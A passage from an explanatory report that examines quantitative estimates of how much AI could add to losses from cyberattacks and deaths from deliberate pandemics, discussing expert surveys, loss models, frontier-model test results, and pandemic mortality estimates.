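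The way the model handles the number of attackers may matter as much as any of the answers. By the researchers' median estimates, a quarter of lone professionals could make the exploit and 8% of those could do the rest, so 2% could build a worm. Multiplying by the 85% chance that somebody is willing gives a 1.7% chance of an attack. That is correct if exactly one person in the group might be willing, because that person has a 2% chance of being able. But if ten people are willing, the chance that at least one of them is able is about 18%. The correction is smaller if the 8% mostly reflects doubt about whether any lone hacker could do the remaining work. Halstead and Righetti say that, in retrospect, a separate term for the number of attackers might have been better. Adding one would raise the estimate, at least for this group.

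The model may also understate the danger because it focuses on elite exploits. Reviewers suggested other kinds of worm that might do comparable damage without an elite exploit, and AI might make some of those possible sooner.

### Asking about the risk directly

A model can omit important factors, so Halstead and Righetti also asked first-wave respondents to estimate the overall risk directly. The median expert put the chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 at 41% if AI supplied the missing skill, about three and a half times the figure without it. The median superforecaster's estimate tripled to 15%.

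These answers fit the model reasonably well. The experts' estimate rose by about 29 percentage points and the superforecasters' by about 10. Each such worm would cost at least $10 billion, so the expected annual loss rises by at least $2.9 billion using the experts' estimates and at least $1 billion using the superforecasters'.

Respondents gave much higher figures for the total damage from all worms in a year. With the AI assistance, the medians rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. Even without it, the totals were about ten times the historical average of roughly $1 billion a year, and Halstead and Righetti find them implausible.

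Part of the gap arises because the total includes every worm in the year, whereas the model counts only the first. More of it probably comes from how the two methods treat extreme losses. The model's damage range ends at $150 billion, but respondents could assign probabilities to losses of up to $10 trillion. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance to losses between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. That alone adds between $1 billion and $10 billion a year to the expected loss, as much as the model's entire estimate of added risk. People find it hard to distinguish a 0.1% chance from a 0.01% chance, but choosing one over the other here changes the expected loss by billions of dollars a year.

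The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile with each other. In the second wave, the median expert gave lone professionals about a 0% chance of doing the rest of the work even if they had an elite exploit, which implies that supplying the exploit would add almost nothing for that group. Yet the experts had given the larger increase when asked directly. They may have expected AI to help with the other steps, or to help stronger attackers too. But one wave had eight experts and the other had four, so the difference may just reflect who replied.

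The relative increase is probably more reliable than any of the totals, because respondents who disagreed about how dangerous worms are today mostly agreed that this capability would multiply the danger several times. A three- to fivefold rise from the historical average of about $1 billion a year would add $2 billion to $4 billion a year, which is within the model's range.

### Nine other attacks

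Most cyberattacks don't have one obvious bottleneck. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack, including ransomware and the disruption of infrastructure. The researchers, many of whom work at the research organisation SaferAI, split the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes per year, which gives their models four factors. They first estimated each factor for attackers who use little or no AI, then how it would change once AI systems reached particular scores on Cybench and BountyBench, two standard tests of hacking ability.

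A developer may report that its new model solves 60% of the tasks in a hacking test, but a government can't tell from that score alone how many dollars of damage to expect. With a way to convert test scores into expected damage, anyone can update the estimate when a new model comes out.

The mapping depends on judgement. Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for one of the nine scenarios, discussed their disagreements and then revised their estimates. To get more estimates, Murray and colleagues used language models to simulate experts, and one human specialist checked the results for implausible values. The simulated estimates of the chance of success were close to the human ones. The simulated estimates of how much AI adds to the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were often much lower, so results that depend on them may be too low by human experts' standards.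 The human experts also disagreed widely with each other about those quantities.

In seven of the nine models, the AI systems available at the time already raised the expected loss. Assuming that AI could reliably do every task in both tests raised it significantly further. No single factor explained most of the increase across the scenarios, and AI didn't consistently favour either amateurs or sophisticated attackers. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, so the lack of a dominant factor is a more useful finding than the size of the increase. If AI helps through all the factors at once, there may be no single capability for developers to watch, and a safeguard aimed at one route will leave much of the added risk in place.

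Anterola and colleagues report that the best systems already solve about 93% of Cybench, so it can barely measure further progress. BountyBench can still measure improvement, because systems have solved at most 5 of its 47 tasks on the first attempt.

### Many small crimes against one disaster

Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026, would add $67.9 billion a year to losses from all cybercrime. They base this estimate on illustrative inputs.

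They divide the $500 billion global baseline into ten kinds of crime. For account theft through deceptive emails, they assume 80 million attempts a year, a 10% success rate and $10,000 of harm per success, which makes $80 billion. They then assume that AI adds 20% more attempts and that these succeed 12% of the time:

**16 million extra attempts × 12% × $10,000 = $19.2 billion**

They repeat this for the other nine kinds and add up the results.

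| Attackers | Added loss per year |
|---|---|
| Low-skilled criminals, ordinary fraudsters and small ransomware gangs | $49.65 billion |
| Organised groups attacking large companies | $18 billion |
| The most sophisticated attackers, including states | $0.25 billion |

About 73% of the added loss therefore comes from the least sophisticated crimes. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that this follows from how they divided the baseline, so it isn't independent evidence that small crimes dominate. The $67.9 billion is also a poor measure of what Mythos adds to earlier models. With the same method, a model that could never complete their main test, a simulated attack on a company, would still add $49.9 billion. On that comparison, the ability to complete the attack accounts for only $18 billion.

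Anterola and colleagues' estimate applies AI's higher success rates only to the extra attempts. If existing attackers' success rates rose by the same amounts in the first six kinds of crime, the total would increase by $96.5 billion, to about $164 billion, with all other assumptions unchanged.

The same conclusion follows from a 20% rise in ordinary cybercrime, without using the ten categories. Such a rise would cost about $100 billion a year, or about $80 billion if spending on prevention stayed the same. The lower figure is eight times the top of the range that Halstead and Righetti give for the first major worm, and a 2% rise would match the top of that range. Because the baseline is uncertain, the 20% rise could cost anywhere from $20 billion to $200 billion, but even $20 billion is double the top of the worm range.

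Nobody has shown that AI has raised cybercrime by 20%, but it could add $100 billion a year in losses through millions of thefts and frauds without causing one incident that reaches the $1 billion threshold in California's and New York's laws. So a developer that concentrated on preventing a disaster could comply with those laws while its model contributed to much larger losses.

### Whether defenders gain as much

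Both dollar estimates assume that AI brings defenders no benefit, Halstead and Righetti's in calculating the added risk from worms and Anterola and colleagues' by setting the benefit to zero. The net effect of AI could therefore be much smaller than either estimate, and AI could conceivably reduce losses overall.

Defenders have several advantages. A software company can use AI to find and fix flaws in its code before release, while attackers have to wait for the product. AI can write repairs as well as exploits. If attackers and defenders use similar models, they may find the same flaws, and a flaw that defenders find first is useless to attackers once users install the repair. Large email and cloud providers also see attacks on millions of customers at once, so they can spot patterns that no single criminal can.

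Security was improving before these models arrived. Halstead and Righetti cite data showing that companies took a median of 112 days to fix serious flaws found in security tests in 2017, but 37 days in 2025. The highest price one broker offers for an exploit has risen from $3 million in 2019 to $7 million, which suggests that good exploits are getting harder to make, though it may also mean that they have become more profitable to use.

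The main difficulty for defenders is getting security patches onto people's computers. AI can help write patches faster, but a hospital may still have to test them and find a time to restart its machines. Data from 2008 to 2014 suggest that half of users took around 100 days or more to install a patch. Halstead and Righetti think that 90% now do so within two weeks to three months for widely used software, though they lack good recent data. The remaining 10% can still be enough for an expensive attack, since both worms of 2017 exploited a flaw that Microsoft had already patched. Announcing a patch can also help attackers by showing them where the flaw is, and AI shortens the time they need to exploit it.

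There is also some evidence that the danger is growing. Halstead and Righetti count about four elite exploits that investigators found in use between 2020 and 2024, and about five in 2025 alone. They used an AI model to sort the cases and call the result preliminary. Better detection could explain part of the rise.

They conclude that releasing more capable models would probably increase the risk from worms for the first two weeks to three months. The longer-term effect is unclear, but defenders might begin to benefit after 6 to 12 months, as older software is replaced by versions that developers have checked with AI. If the added risk lasted only three months, an annual rate of $1 billion to $10 billion would total $250 million to $2.5 billion. But AI companies release new models every few months. If each model can find flaws that its predecessor missed, one dangerous period may begin before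 the previous one has ended.

Anterola and colleagues think AI defences against ordinary crime are most mature for the cheap, common attacks that make up most of their $67.9 billion estimate of added losses, though they cite no measurement. If defenders prevented half of the added losses from those attacks, the estimate would fall to $43.1 billion, and if they prevented all of them, it would fall to $18.25 billion.

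The balance between attackers and defenders is unlikely to be the same everywhere. A cloud company with thousands of engineers can use a new model to protect itself within days, but a small business or a town council may have nobody to do it. Even if AI helps defenders more on average, losses could rise among those slowest to adopt it.

### Models released since the survey

When Halstead and Righetti ran their survey, the best AI models were good at finding flaws but weak at turning them into working exploits. The median superforecaster expected AI to gain that skill in 2029, and the median expert in 2031. Halstead and Righetti say that exploit development improved dramatically with Mythos, so both forecasts now look too late.

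The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Anterola and colleagues collected results from this test.

| Model | Release | Average steps completed | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | About 11 | 0 of 10 |
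| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

GPT-4o had a tenth of the computing budget of the others, which explains some of the gap but surely not most of it. The success rates are imprecise, since two successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 56%, and six in ten with roughly 26% to 88%. But no model from before April 2026 had completed the attack, and performance was still improving with larger computing budgets when the tests ended.

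A simulated network is also easier to attack in some ways than a real company, and the test starts from a fixed point of entry. Anterola and colleagues use the 60% success rate in their loss estimate, but they get about 8% when they multiply the chances of success at each stage, using values from Murray and colleagues' ransomware model. They don't resolve this sevenfold difference. With the lower rate, the added loss from organised groups would fall from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

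OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at its Critical level for cybersecurity in September 2026. A model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from only a general instruction. The first ability is at least as demanding as the technical part of the worm scenario, in which a hacker works full time with AI for three months. If Astra qualified the first way, at least one AI system now has the skill that Halstead and Righetti treated as hypothetical.

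Their scenario also assumes that anyone can download the model and that it refuses nothing. In July 2026, they judged that AI had not met their test, because Anthropic had not publicly released a version of Mythos without strong cyber safeguards. They found it hard to rule out that an open-weight model as capable as Mythos would meet it. The results from the simulated network can't settle this, because they measure what models do alone, while the test concerns how many moderately skilled people succeed with a model's help.

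The added $1 billion to $10 billion a year is therefore best read as an estimate of losses if such a model became freely available, whether through an open release, theft of a restricted model's parameters, or failure of its safeguards. Survey respondents had to imagine both the capability and unrestricted access to it. The capability has since become much less hypothetical, so the estimate now depends mainly on how long access stays restricted and how many systems defenders repair in the meantime.

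## How estimates of tens of millions of pandemic deaths are made

Estimates for biological attacks usually start from deaths, whereas the cyber estimates start from dollars. No known attack has caused a pandemic, so the figures come from natural outbreaks, computer simulations and staged exercises. Nearly all of them can be written as the same multiplication:

**deaths = population × share infected × fatality rate**

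The fatality rate here is the share of infected people who die. If a quarter of the world's 8 billion people catch a disease and 1% of them die, the toll is 20 million. The toll is also 20 million if 5% of people catch a disease that kills 5% of those infected.

The share of people infected depends on how easily the disease spreads and how people respond. Epidemiologists measure spread with the *reproduction number*, the average number of people each infected person infects. An outbreak grows while that number is above 1 and shrinks while it is below 1. In the simplest textbook model, where nobody is immune at the start and nobody changes their behaviour, a disease with a reproduction number of 1.7 infects about 69% of the population, and one with a number of 3 infects about 94%.

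At a 1% fatality rate, infecting 69% of the world would kill 55 million people. The example's figure of 20 million deaths depends on distancing, vaccines or existing immunity stopping the disease after it has infected a quarter of the population. People who disagree about whether a pandemic would kill 20 million or 55 million may have the same view of the disease but different expectations of how well governments would respond.

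### What COVID-19 and the 1918 influenza killed

Countries reported 5.42 million deaths from COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021. Many other victims were never tested, and some countries record deaths poorly, so statisticians estimate *excess deaths*, meaning deaths beyond the number expected from earlier years. *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential* (Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues) describes how the World Health Organization (WHO) did this. WHO used monthly deaths from 2015–2019 to project deaths for 2020 and 2021, then subtracted the projection from actual deaths. It estimated 14.8 million excess deaths (95% interval 13.2–16.6 million), 2.7 times the reported toll.

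Where countries had no usable monthly records, WHO had to estimate the actual deaths as well as the expected ones. This matters most for India, where WHO estimates 34 excess deaths per 10,000 people, ten times the reported rate. That is almost 5 million deaths, about a third of the world total. The Indian government rejected the method. In the United States, where records are good, WHO estimates 28 per 10,000, compared with 25 reported.

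*Estimating Excess Mortality Due to the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wang et al., 2022) puts excess deaths over the same two years at 18.2 million (interval 17.1 million to 19.6 million). It used different models for expected deaths and for countries with poor data. Its interval doesn't overlap with WHO's, so the true number must lie outside at least one of the two. The Economist continued its own estimate after 2021 and gave a range of roughly 18 million to 33.5 million deaths by late 2023.

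Excess deaths also include people whom the virus didn't kill directly, such as patients who died because hospitals were full. They subtract deaths that the pandemic prevented, for instance by reducing traffic. In Australia and New Zealand, prevented deaths outnumbered additional deaths in those two years. Madhav and colleagues think 11 million to 12 million direct deaths would be consistent with WHO's total. The estimated death toll of COVID-19 is therefore 5 million, 12 million, 15 million or more than 20 million, depending on which deaths one counts and when one stops counting.

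Estimates for the 1918 influenza pandemic vary even more. The usual figure of 50 million deaths comes from *Updating the Accounts* (Johnson and Mueller, 2002), which compiled studies of individual countries. Johnson and Mueller thought the real toll might be twice as high. *Reassessing the Global Mortality Burden of the 1918 Influenza Pandemic* (Spreeuwenberg, Kroneman and Paget, 2018) extrapolated from places with good death records and got 17.4 million. About 1.8 billion people were alive at the time, so these estimates range from about 1% to more than 5% of the world's population.

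The 1918 pandemic killed about 15 times as large a share of the world's population as COVID-19 if it caused 50 million deaths, and about 5 times as large a share if it caused 17.4 million. Both ratios use WHO's estimate of excess deaths for COVID-19. Madhav and colleagues call 1918 "orders of magnitude more severe" than COVID-19, but they compare a high estimate for 1918, up to 5% of the world's population, with only the reported deaths for COVID-19, 0.08%.

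These two pandemics allow a crude estimate of the average yearly toll. If the 1918 influenza killed 50 million people, a disease that killed the same share of today's population would kill about 220 million. Adding 15 million for COVID-19 and dividing by the 126 years from 1900 to 2025 gives about 1.9 million deaths a year. The milder influenza pandemics of 1957, 1968 and 2009 add little. The estimate depends mostly on the 1918 toll, which is uncertain. The average falls to 0.7 million deaths a year if that toll was 17.4 million and rises to 3.6 million if it was 100 million.

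Scaling up by population also assumes that a repeat of the 1918 pandemic would be as deadly as the original. That probably underestimates modern medicine, since doctors in 1918 had no antibiotics. But the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, points out that today's crowded cities help diseases spread (NTI, 2018).

### A simulation of 100,000 years

Madhav and colleagues try to get around the shortage of history by simulating outbreaks, much as insurers simulate hurricanes and earthquakes. They proceed as follows:

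1. They use past outbreaks to give each input, such as how easily a disease spreads and how often it kills, a range of possible values with a probability for each.
2. They draw one value for each input at random, which defines one outbreak.
3. They simulate how that outbreak spreads around the world, given where people live and travel, how well prepared each country is, and what medicines and control measures it uses. The outbreak ends when transmission stops.
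4. They repeat this until they have 100,000 simulated years containing millions of possible outbreaks. Every one of those years is a version of next year, and none is a prediction about the distant future.
5. They rank the results by deaths to get an exceedance curve.

The last step is simple counting. One per cent of 100,000 years is 1,000 years, so the 1-in-100-year toll is roughly that of the thousandth-deadliest year. These are some points on the curve for respiratory diseases, a category that covers pandemic influenza and new coronaviruses:

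| Return period | Yearly chance | Deaths, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10% | 1,400 |
| 20 years | 5% | 5.6 million |
| 50 years | 2% | 35 million |
| 100 years | 1% | 68 million |
| 1,000 years | 0.1% | 220 million |

The toll is 4,000 times as high at the 20-year point as at the 10-year point. Most simulated outbreaks die out early, and most of the rest reach much of the world. About 93% of all simulated outbreaks kill fewer than 80,000 people, and only 2.3% kill between 80,000 and 8 million.

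The simulations average 2.5 million deaths a year, but in about 93% of simulated years, no outbreak begins that will kill more than 80,000 people. Most of the average comes from rare disasters. Pandemics that kill more than 200 million people start about once every 730 years and kill 330 million on average. That works out to 450,000 deaths a year, nearly a fifth of the overall average, from pandemics larger than any living person has seen. Outbreaks that kill fewer than 8 million people contribute only 3%.

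The average annual death toll from pandemics is close to the 2.4 million deaths that ordinary chest infections cause each year. Health ministries see deaths from chest infections every winter, but the simulation gives a 34% chance that 25 years pass without a respiratory pandemic that kills at least 10 million people.

The curve may be too high. It puts the yearly chance of a pandemic with at least 10 million deaths at 4.2%, which implies about five since 1900, but there have been only two. If the chance had been 4.2% throughout, we would see two or fewer about 10% of the time, so the record is some evidence against the simulation but doesn't refute it. Madhav and colleagues would reply that the danger has grown because diseases are jumping from animals to people more often and travellers carry them further. The average of 2.5 million is also within the range from the crude historical calculation,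 although that range is too wide to confirm much.

One of their best-known conclusions doesn't quite fit their curve. They put the chance of an event as deadly as COVID-19 at 2% to 3% a year, and they give COVID-19's toll as 6.5 million reported deaths. On the curve, a toll that size has a nearly 5% chance each year. A chance of 2% to 3% corresponds to roughly 20 million to 35 million deaths, so perhaps they had unreported deaths in mind. Either estimate supports their main point, that COVID-19 wasn't a once-in-a-century event. But a government should spend more if it plans for such a pandemic every 20 years rather than every 40.

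The intervals around these figures look narrower than they should. The 95% interval for the 1-in-100-year toll is 58 million to 80 million, but it reflects only which simulated years were sampled, not the chance that the model is wrong. Madhav and colleagues acknowledge this, and give no interval for the 2.5 million because it would suggest false precision. They are least sure about the largest pandemics, which might provoke drastic measures that save many lives, or might cause societies to collapse. Outsiders can't fully check the work, because much of the data and code is proprietary. Six of the seven researchers work or have worked for Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company.

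The estimate of 2.5 million is described as a lower bound because it leaves out bacteria, diseases unknown to science, and deaths after a pandemic disease becomes seasonal. It also leaves out accidental and deliberate releases, so the risk of an attack has to be added to the curve.

### Exercises that end in 150 million or 271 million deaths

Some of the largest published death tolls come from *tabletop exercises*, in which officials and experts respond to an invented crisis. In Clade X, held in May 2018, ten prominent Americans played the country's leaders while a terrorist group's engineered disease spread around the world. In the scenario, the disease killed 150 million people within a year, including 15 million in the United States, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Clade X pandemic exercise highlights policies needed* (2018). Business Insider's *A leading medical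 institution created a simulation* gives the same toll, but after 20 months.

The estimated death toll depends heavily on the assumed fatality rate. In the model behind the exercise, half of the people who catch the disease from others need hospital treatment and a fifth of those die, so about 10% die overall (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2022). At that rate, it would take 1.5 billion infections, about a fifth of the world's population, to kill 150 million people in the exercise's scenario, which had no vaccine. With COVID-19's fatality rate, which was below 1% in most countries, the same number of infections would have killed fewer than 15 million.

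The American toll implies that nearly half of Americans caught the disease, compared with under a fifth of people elsewhere. Part of that difference may be because the modellers simulated the United States separately and in more detail, and introduced cases into two American towns to fit the exercise's scenario.

Newspapers often quoted a much higher figure. Eric Toner, who designed the exercise, told Business Insider that such a disease could kill 900 million people if attempts to make a vaccine kept failing. At a 10% fatality rate, though, the disease would have killed about 760 million people even if it had infected everyone alive in 2018. To kill 900 million, it would have to become deadlier as it spread, perhaps because hospitals could no longer cope.

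NTI's 2021 exercise ended with 271 million deaths. Yassif, O'Prey and Isaac (2021), in *Strengthening Global Systems to Prevent and Respond to High-Consequence Biological Threats*, report the assumptions in unusual detail. A terrorist attack infects 150 people with a disease that has a reproduction number of 3 and kills about 10% of those who catch it, and existing vaccines don't work. The modellers then sort the world's countries by how well their governments respond:

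- About 1.5 billion people live in countries with an effective response, which pushes the reproduction number below 1 after about nine months.
- Another 1.5 billion live in countries with a modest response, which relax too early and don't get below 1 until month fourteen.
- The remaining 4.4 billion live in countries with a poor response, where the number falls to 1.8 and stays there.

The modellers assume that for a year and a half, most of humanity lives under governments that never bring the disease under control. This assumption affects the estimated death toll as much as any property of the disease. It may be too pessimistic even for badly run countries, because people who see their neighbours dying tend to stay at home whatever the government says.

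The fictional death toll also depends heavily on when the exercise ends. It was 1.3 million after eight months, 27 million after a year and 271 million seven months after that. The last figure leaves out later deaths. It is only 8.5% of the 3.2 billion cases, so with a 10% fatality rate, tens of millions of people who were already ill would still have died.

Death tolls in other exercises depend heavily on the scenario. The exercise described in NTI (2020) ended with more than 50 million deaths and the one in NTI (2022) with more than 120 million, although both had a little over 2 billion cases. In Event 201, an exercise that the Johns Hopkins center helped run in October 2019, a fictional new coronavirus killed 65 million people in 18 months. *Event 201 Model* (Rivers, 2019) gives the disease an average reproduction number of 1.7 and a fatality rate of 7%.

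| Exercise | Cases | Deaths | Deaths as a share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTI, 2020 | More than 2 billion | More than 50 million | About 2.5% |
| Event 201, 2019 | About 900 million (implied) | 65 million | 7% (assumed) |
| NTI, 2022 | 2.2 billion | More than 120 million | About 5.5% |
| Clade X, 2018 | About 1.5 billion (implied) | 150 million | 10% (assumed) |
| NTI, 2021 | 3.2 billion | 271 million | 8.5% at the end |

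None of these tolls is a forecast, because nobody assigned them a probability. The designers chose a disease bad enough to test the players and then calculated how many people it would kill. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security says the Clade X scenario and its model's inputs were fictional. NTI's 2018 infographic nevertheless says the exercise "predicted" 150 million deaths. The scenario may well be "quite plausible", as Toner says, but it could still be very unlikely.

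In the models, outbreaks also tend to continue as they began. Rivers warns that real outbreaks keep changing course as people change their behaviour, which usually slows the spread. But her figures cover only 600 cities, which biases them downward. Nautilus, a science magazine, called the figure of 65 million "likely far too high" as a guide to COVID-19, but excess deaths since then make it look less implausible than it did in 2020.

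On the simulated curve, a natural respiratory pandemic as deadly as Clade X occurs roughly once every 333 years on average, and one as deadly as NTI's 2021 scenario occurs less than once every 1,000 years. These figures can't be used to estimate the likelihood of an attack, because the simulation doesn't include deliberate attacks.

### Would a deliberate outbreak be worse?

There are good reasons to think that a deliberate pandemic could be deadlier than a natural one. Evolution favours diseases that spread, and whether they kill is largely incidental. A person who wanted to kill as many people as possible might look for a combination of spread and fatality that evolution does not favour. Natural outbreaks also tend to begin with a few people in one place, and many die out by chance. An attack could begin with many people, or in several places, and the attackers could try again if it failed.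 In her foreword to the report by Yassif and colleagues, Margaret Hamburg of NTI urges governments to prepare for events potentially orders of magnitude more severe than COVID-19.

Toner is less convinced that the origin matters. He thinks a virus like the one in Clade X could just as easily emerge naturally, and that the response would be much the same. Once a disease is spreading, its toll depends on the same three terms however it started. The argument that an attack would be worse therefore rests mostly on whether an attacker could obtain a disease outside the natural range, which nobody has shown in practice.

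Most attempts would probably fail long before that point, because an attacker has to obtain a dangerous agent, keep it effective and release it, all without being caught. A disease altered in a laboratory has no record of spreading among people, and a change that makes it more dangerous in one way may weaken it in another. Groups with political aims also have a strong reason to avoid pandemics, which would kill their own supporters.

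That last argument has two weaknesses. First, a few groups do want mass death. The fictional attackers in Clade X wanted to shrink the world's population, and the designers modelled them largely on Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released a chemical weapon on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Second, attackers can cause more harm than they intend. In NTI's 2021 scenario the terrorists meant to hurt one neighbouring country, and in its 2022 scenario they meant to damage a country's cattle industry.

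The historical record of biological attacks is sparse. Aum Shinrikyo tried to use biological weapons before it turned to chemical ones, and its attempts caused no known deaths. In 1984 a cult in Oregon made 751 people ill and killed nobody. Contaminated letters killed five people in the United States in 2001. States have killed far more people. Estimates of deaths from Japan's biological attacks on China during the Second World War range from thousands to hundreds of thousands, although those outbreaks remained regional.

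This is decent evidence that small groups struggle to kill many people with biological weapons, but poor evidence about a contagious attack, because the agents in the three attacks by small groups or individuals don't pass easily from person to person. Even if all three had been serious attempts to start a pandemic, each with a 50% chance of success, there would be a one in eight chance that all of them failed.

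Attacks can be a serious danger even if most of them fail. Suppose, for illustration, that 99 attacks in 100 kill nobody and one kills 20 million people. The average is then 200,000 deaths per attack. At one attack a year, that is about 8% of the 2.5 million expected deaths a year that Madhav and colleagues estimate for natural respiratory pandemics.

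## How much AI adds to the risk of a deliberate epidemic

The average yearly toll of biological attacks depends on how many people attempt one and how often they succeed, and AI could raise both. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), Luca Righetti, who also co-wrote GovAI's papers on cybercrime and worms, estimates the yearly chance that an individual or a group of up to five people starts an epidemic with an engineered virus. He counts an outbreak as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people within three years.

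The model leaves out states, larger groups such as Aum Shinrikyo, and agents that don't spread between people, so it doesn't estimate the total risk from biological attacks. Righetti chose lone attackers because they have little chance of succeeding today, and AI could therefore increase their chances the most.

### From 220 million people to one attack a century

The model multiplies six quantities:

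**people × share able to make a virus × share who get past practical obstacles × share who try × chance of an epidemic × deaths per epidemic**

Righetti first counts people who have some relevant education and could afford the equipment. He extrapolates from American data on degrees and wealth to the whole world, which gives about 150,000 biologists with a PhD and laboratory training, 20 million people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics ("science graduates" below), and 200 million others.

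Righetti then estimates how many of them could make a known virus in a working laboratory. Some of the experts he interviewed thought that even a biologist with a PhD would struggle outside their own speciality, while others thought most novices could learn how from online resources. He settles on 20% of the laboratory biologists, 1% of the science graduates and 0.1% of the others.

These shares depend partly on how long people persist. Righetti estimates that about a third of attackers who put in a month's work would continue for three months, and 8% for a year. Median answers to a survey he used imply that, among science graduates, 85% of successes would come from people who work for at least six months. To change the totals much, AI would have to get novices to succeed within three to six months, before most of them give up.

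An attacker also has to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and avoid the police. Righetti thinks that about 67% of the capable biologists and 26% of the other capable people would manage this. (His summary table labels these figures as the share who would be "caught or stopped", but his detailed tables show that they are the share who would succeed.) In one of his sources, a database of terrorists' attempts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, individuals who sought biological agents got them in 10 of 48 cases.

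Very few capable people would try to start an epidemic. Righetti estimates that each year 0.3 per million laboratory biologists, 0.03 per million science graduates and 0.01 per million others would spend at least a month trying. He has little evidence for these rates. He finds about two science graduates in thirty years who might have pursued a contagious agent if they could, and he also considers how often Americans try to assassinate their president. Public records surely miss some attempts. For example, they show about eight American incidents involving the poison ricin this century, but some experts told him the true number is more than ten a year.

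Even so, the rates may be too high. If all 20 million science graduates were as willing to attempt an attack as the capable ones, a rate of 0.03 per million per year would mean 18 serious attempts in thirty years, nine times as many as Righetti found.

Finally, he gives a released virus about a 20% chance of causing an epidemic. He multiplies a 40% chance that at least one known virus is suitable, a 50% chance that the attacker picks a suitable one, and an 80% chance that it then spreads, then rounds the resulting 16% up to 20%.

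Righetti then imagines an AI system that, in a randomised trial, adds ten percentage points to the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza within three months. It also helps them write attack plans that a panel of security experts rates as satisfactory. The table shows his estimates without and with this system, separated by a slash. The last column is the product of the others.

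| Group | People | Able to make a virus | Get past obstacles | Would try, per million a year | Yearly chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biologists | 150,000 | 20% / 40% | 67% / 67% | 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.60% / 1.2% |
| Science graduates | 20 million | 1% / 11% | 26% / 26% | 0.03 / 0.06 | 0.16% / 3.4% |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% / 1% | 26% / 26% | 0.01 / 0.02 | 0.05% / 1.0% |
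| All | 220 million | | | | 0.8% / 5.7% |

If each attack has a 20% chance of causing an epidemic, AI raises the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.16% to 1.1%. Righetti's simulations, which draw each input at random from a range, give 0.15% and 1.05%. People who aren't laboratory biologists account for about a quarter of the chance of an attack without AI and nearly four-fifths with it.

Only about a third of the increase comes from what the laboratory trial would measure. If AI only raised science graduates' success rate from 1% to 11%, the chance of an epidemic would reach 0.47%. Righetti also assumes that the same AI would help the biologists and the others in the laboratory, which brings the chance to 0.69%. Nearly half of the total increase comes from his assumption that people without a biology PhD would be twice as willing to try once they knew that AI improved their odds. This effect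 is plausible, but nobody has measured it, and some of his reviewers thought it too speculative to include.

The second test does not change Righetti's numbers. He keeps the share who get past the obstacles the same because he expects the people AI newly enables to be worse at planning than those who could have succeeded alone, and he assumes this roughly cancels the benefit of better plans.

### Why the expected deaths look too low

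Righetti uses past natural epidemics to estimate that an attack that causes an epidemic would kill about 2.5 million people, with a 90% range from 100,000 to 10 million. Six subject experts and five superforecasters read a draft of his reasoning and then made their own estimates.

| | Without the AI system | With the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti: yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02%–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15%–12.75%) |
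| Righetti: expected deaths a year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| Reviewers: yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.1% (0.01%–1%) | 0.6% (0.1%–3.3%) |
| Reviewers: expected deaths a year | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

Multiplying 1.05% by 2.5 million gives about 26,000 deaths a year, but Righetti's result is 14,000. The two differ because 2.5 million is close to the mean number of deaths per epidemic, while 1.05% and 14,000 are medians, the middle results of his simulations. His range for deaths per epidemic is heavily skewed: the median of such a range is about 1 million, but a few very deadly epidemics raise the mean to between 2 and 3 million. Dividing 14,000 by 1.05% gives 1.3 million deaths per epidemic, which is much closer to that median than to the mean.

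A budget should be based on the expected annual loss, which is the mean of the simulations' results rather than the median, and so counts the worst results in full. If the results follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), which Righetti often assumes for his inputs, the intervals imply means of very roughly 8,000 deaths a year without the AI system and 60,000 with it. The added risk would then be around 50,000 deaths a year rather than 12,000. These means are only as reliable as the top ends of the intervals, which are the hardest parts to estimate.

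The typical epidemic in this model kills about a million people, and only about 5% kill more than 10 million. The yearly chance of any epidemic in the model is 1.05%, so one that deadly would come about once in 1,900 years. Warnings about lone attackers who kill tens of millions therefore describe the model's most extreme outcomes. In a separate scenario where AI also helps find more dangerous viruses, Righetti raises the estimate of deaths per epidemic to 10 million, with a range up to 100 million, and expected deaths reach 52,000 a year.

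Madhav and colleagues estimate that natural respiratory pandemics kill an average of 2.5 million people a year. Righetti's 14,000 is about 0.6% of that, and a mean of 60,000 would be about 2.4%. Righetti's figure for one epidemic is also 2.5 million, but this is a coincidence.

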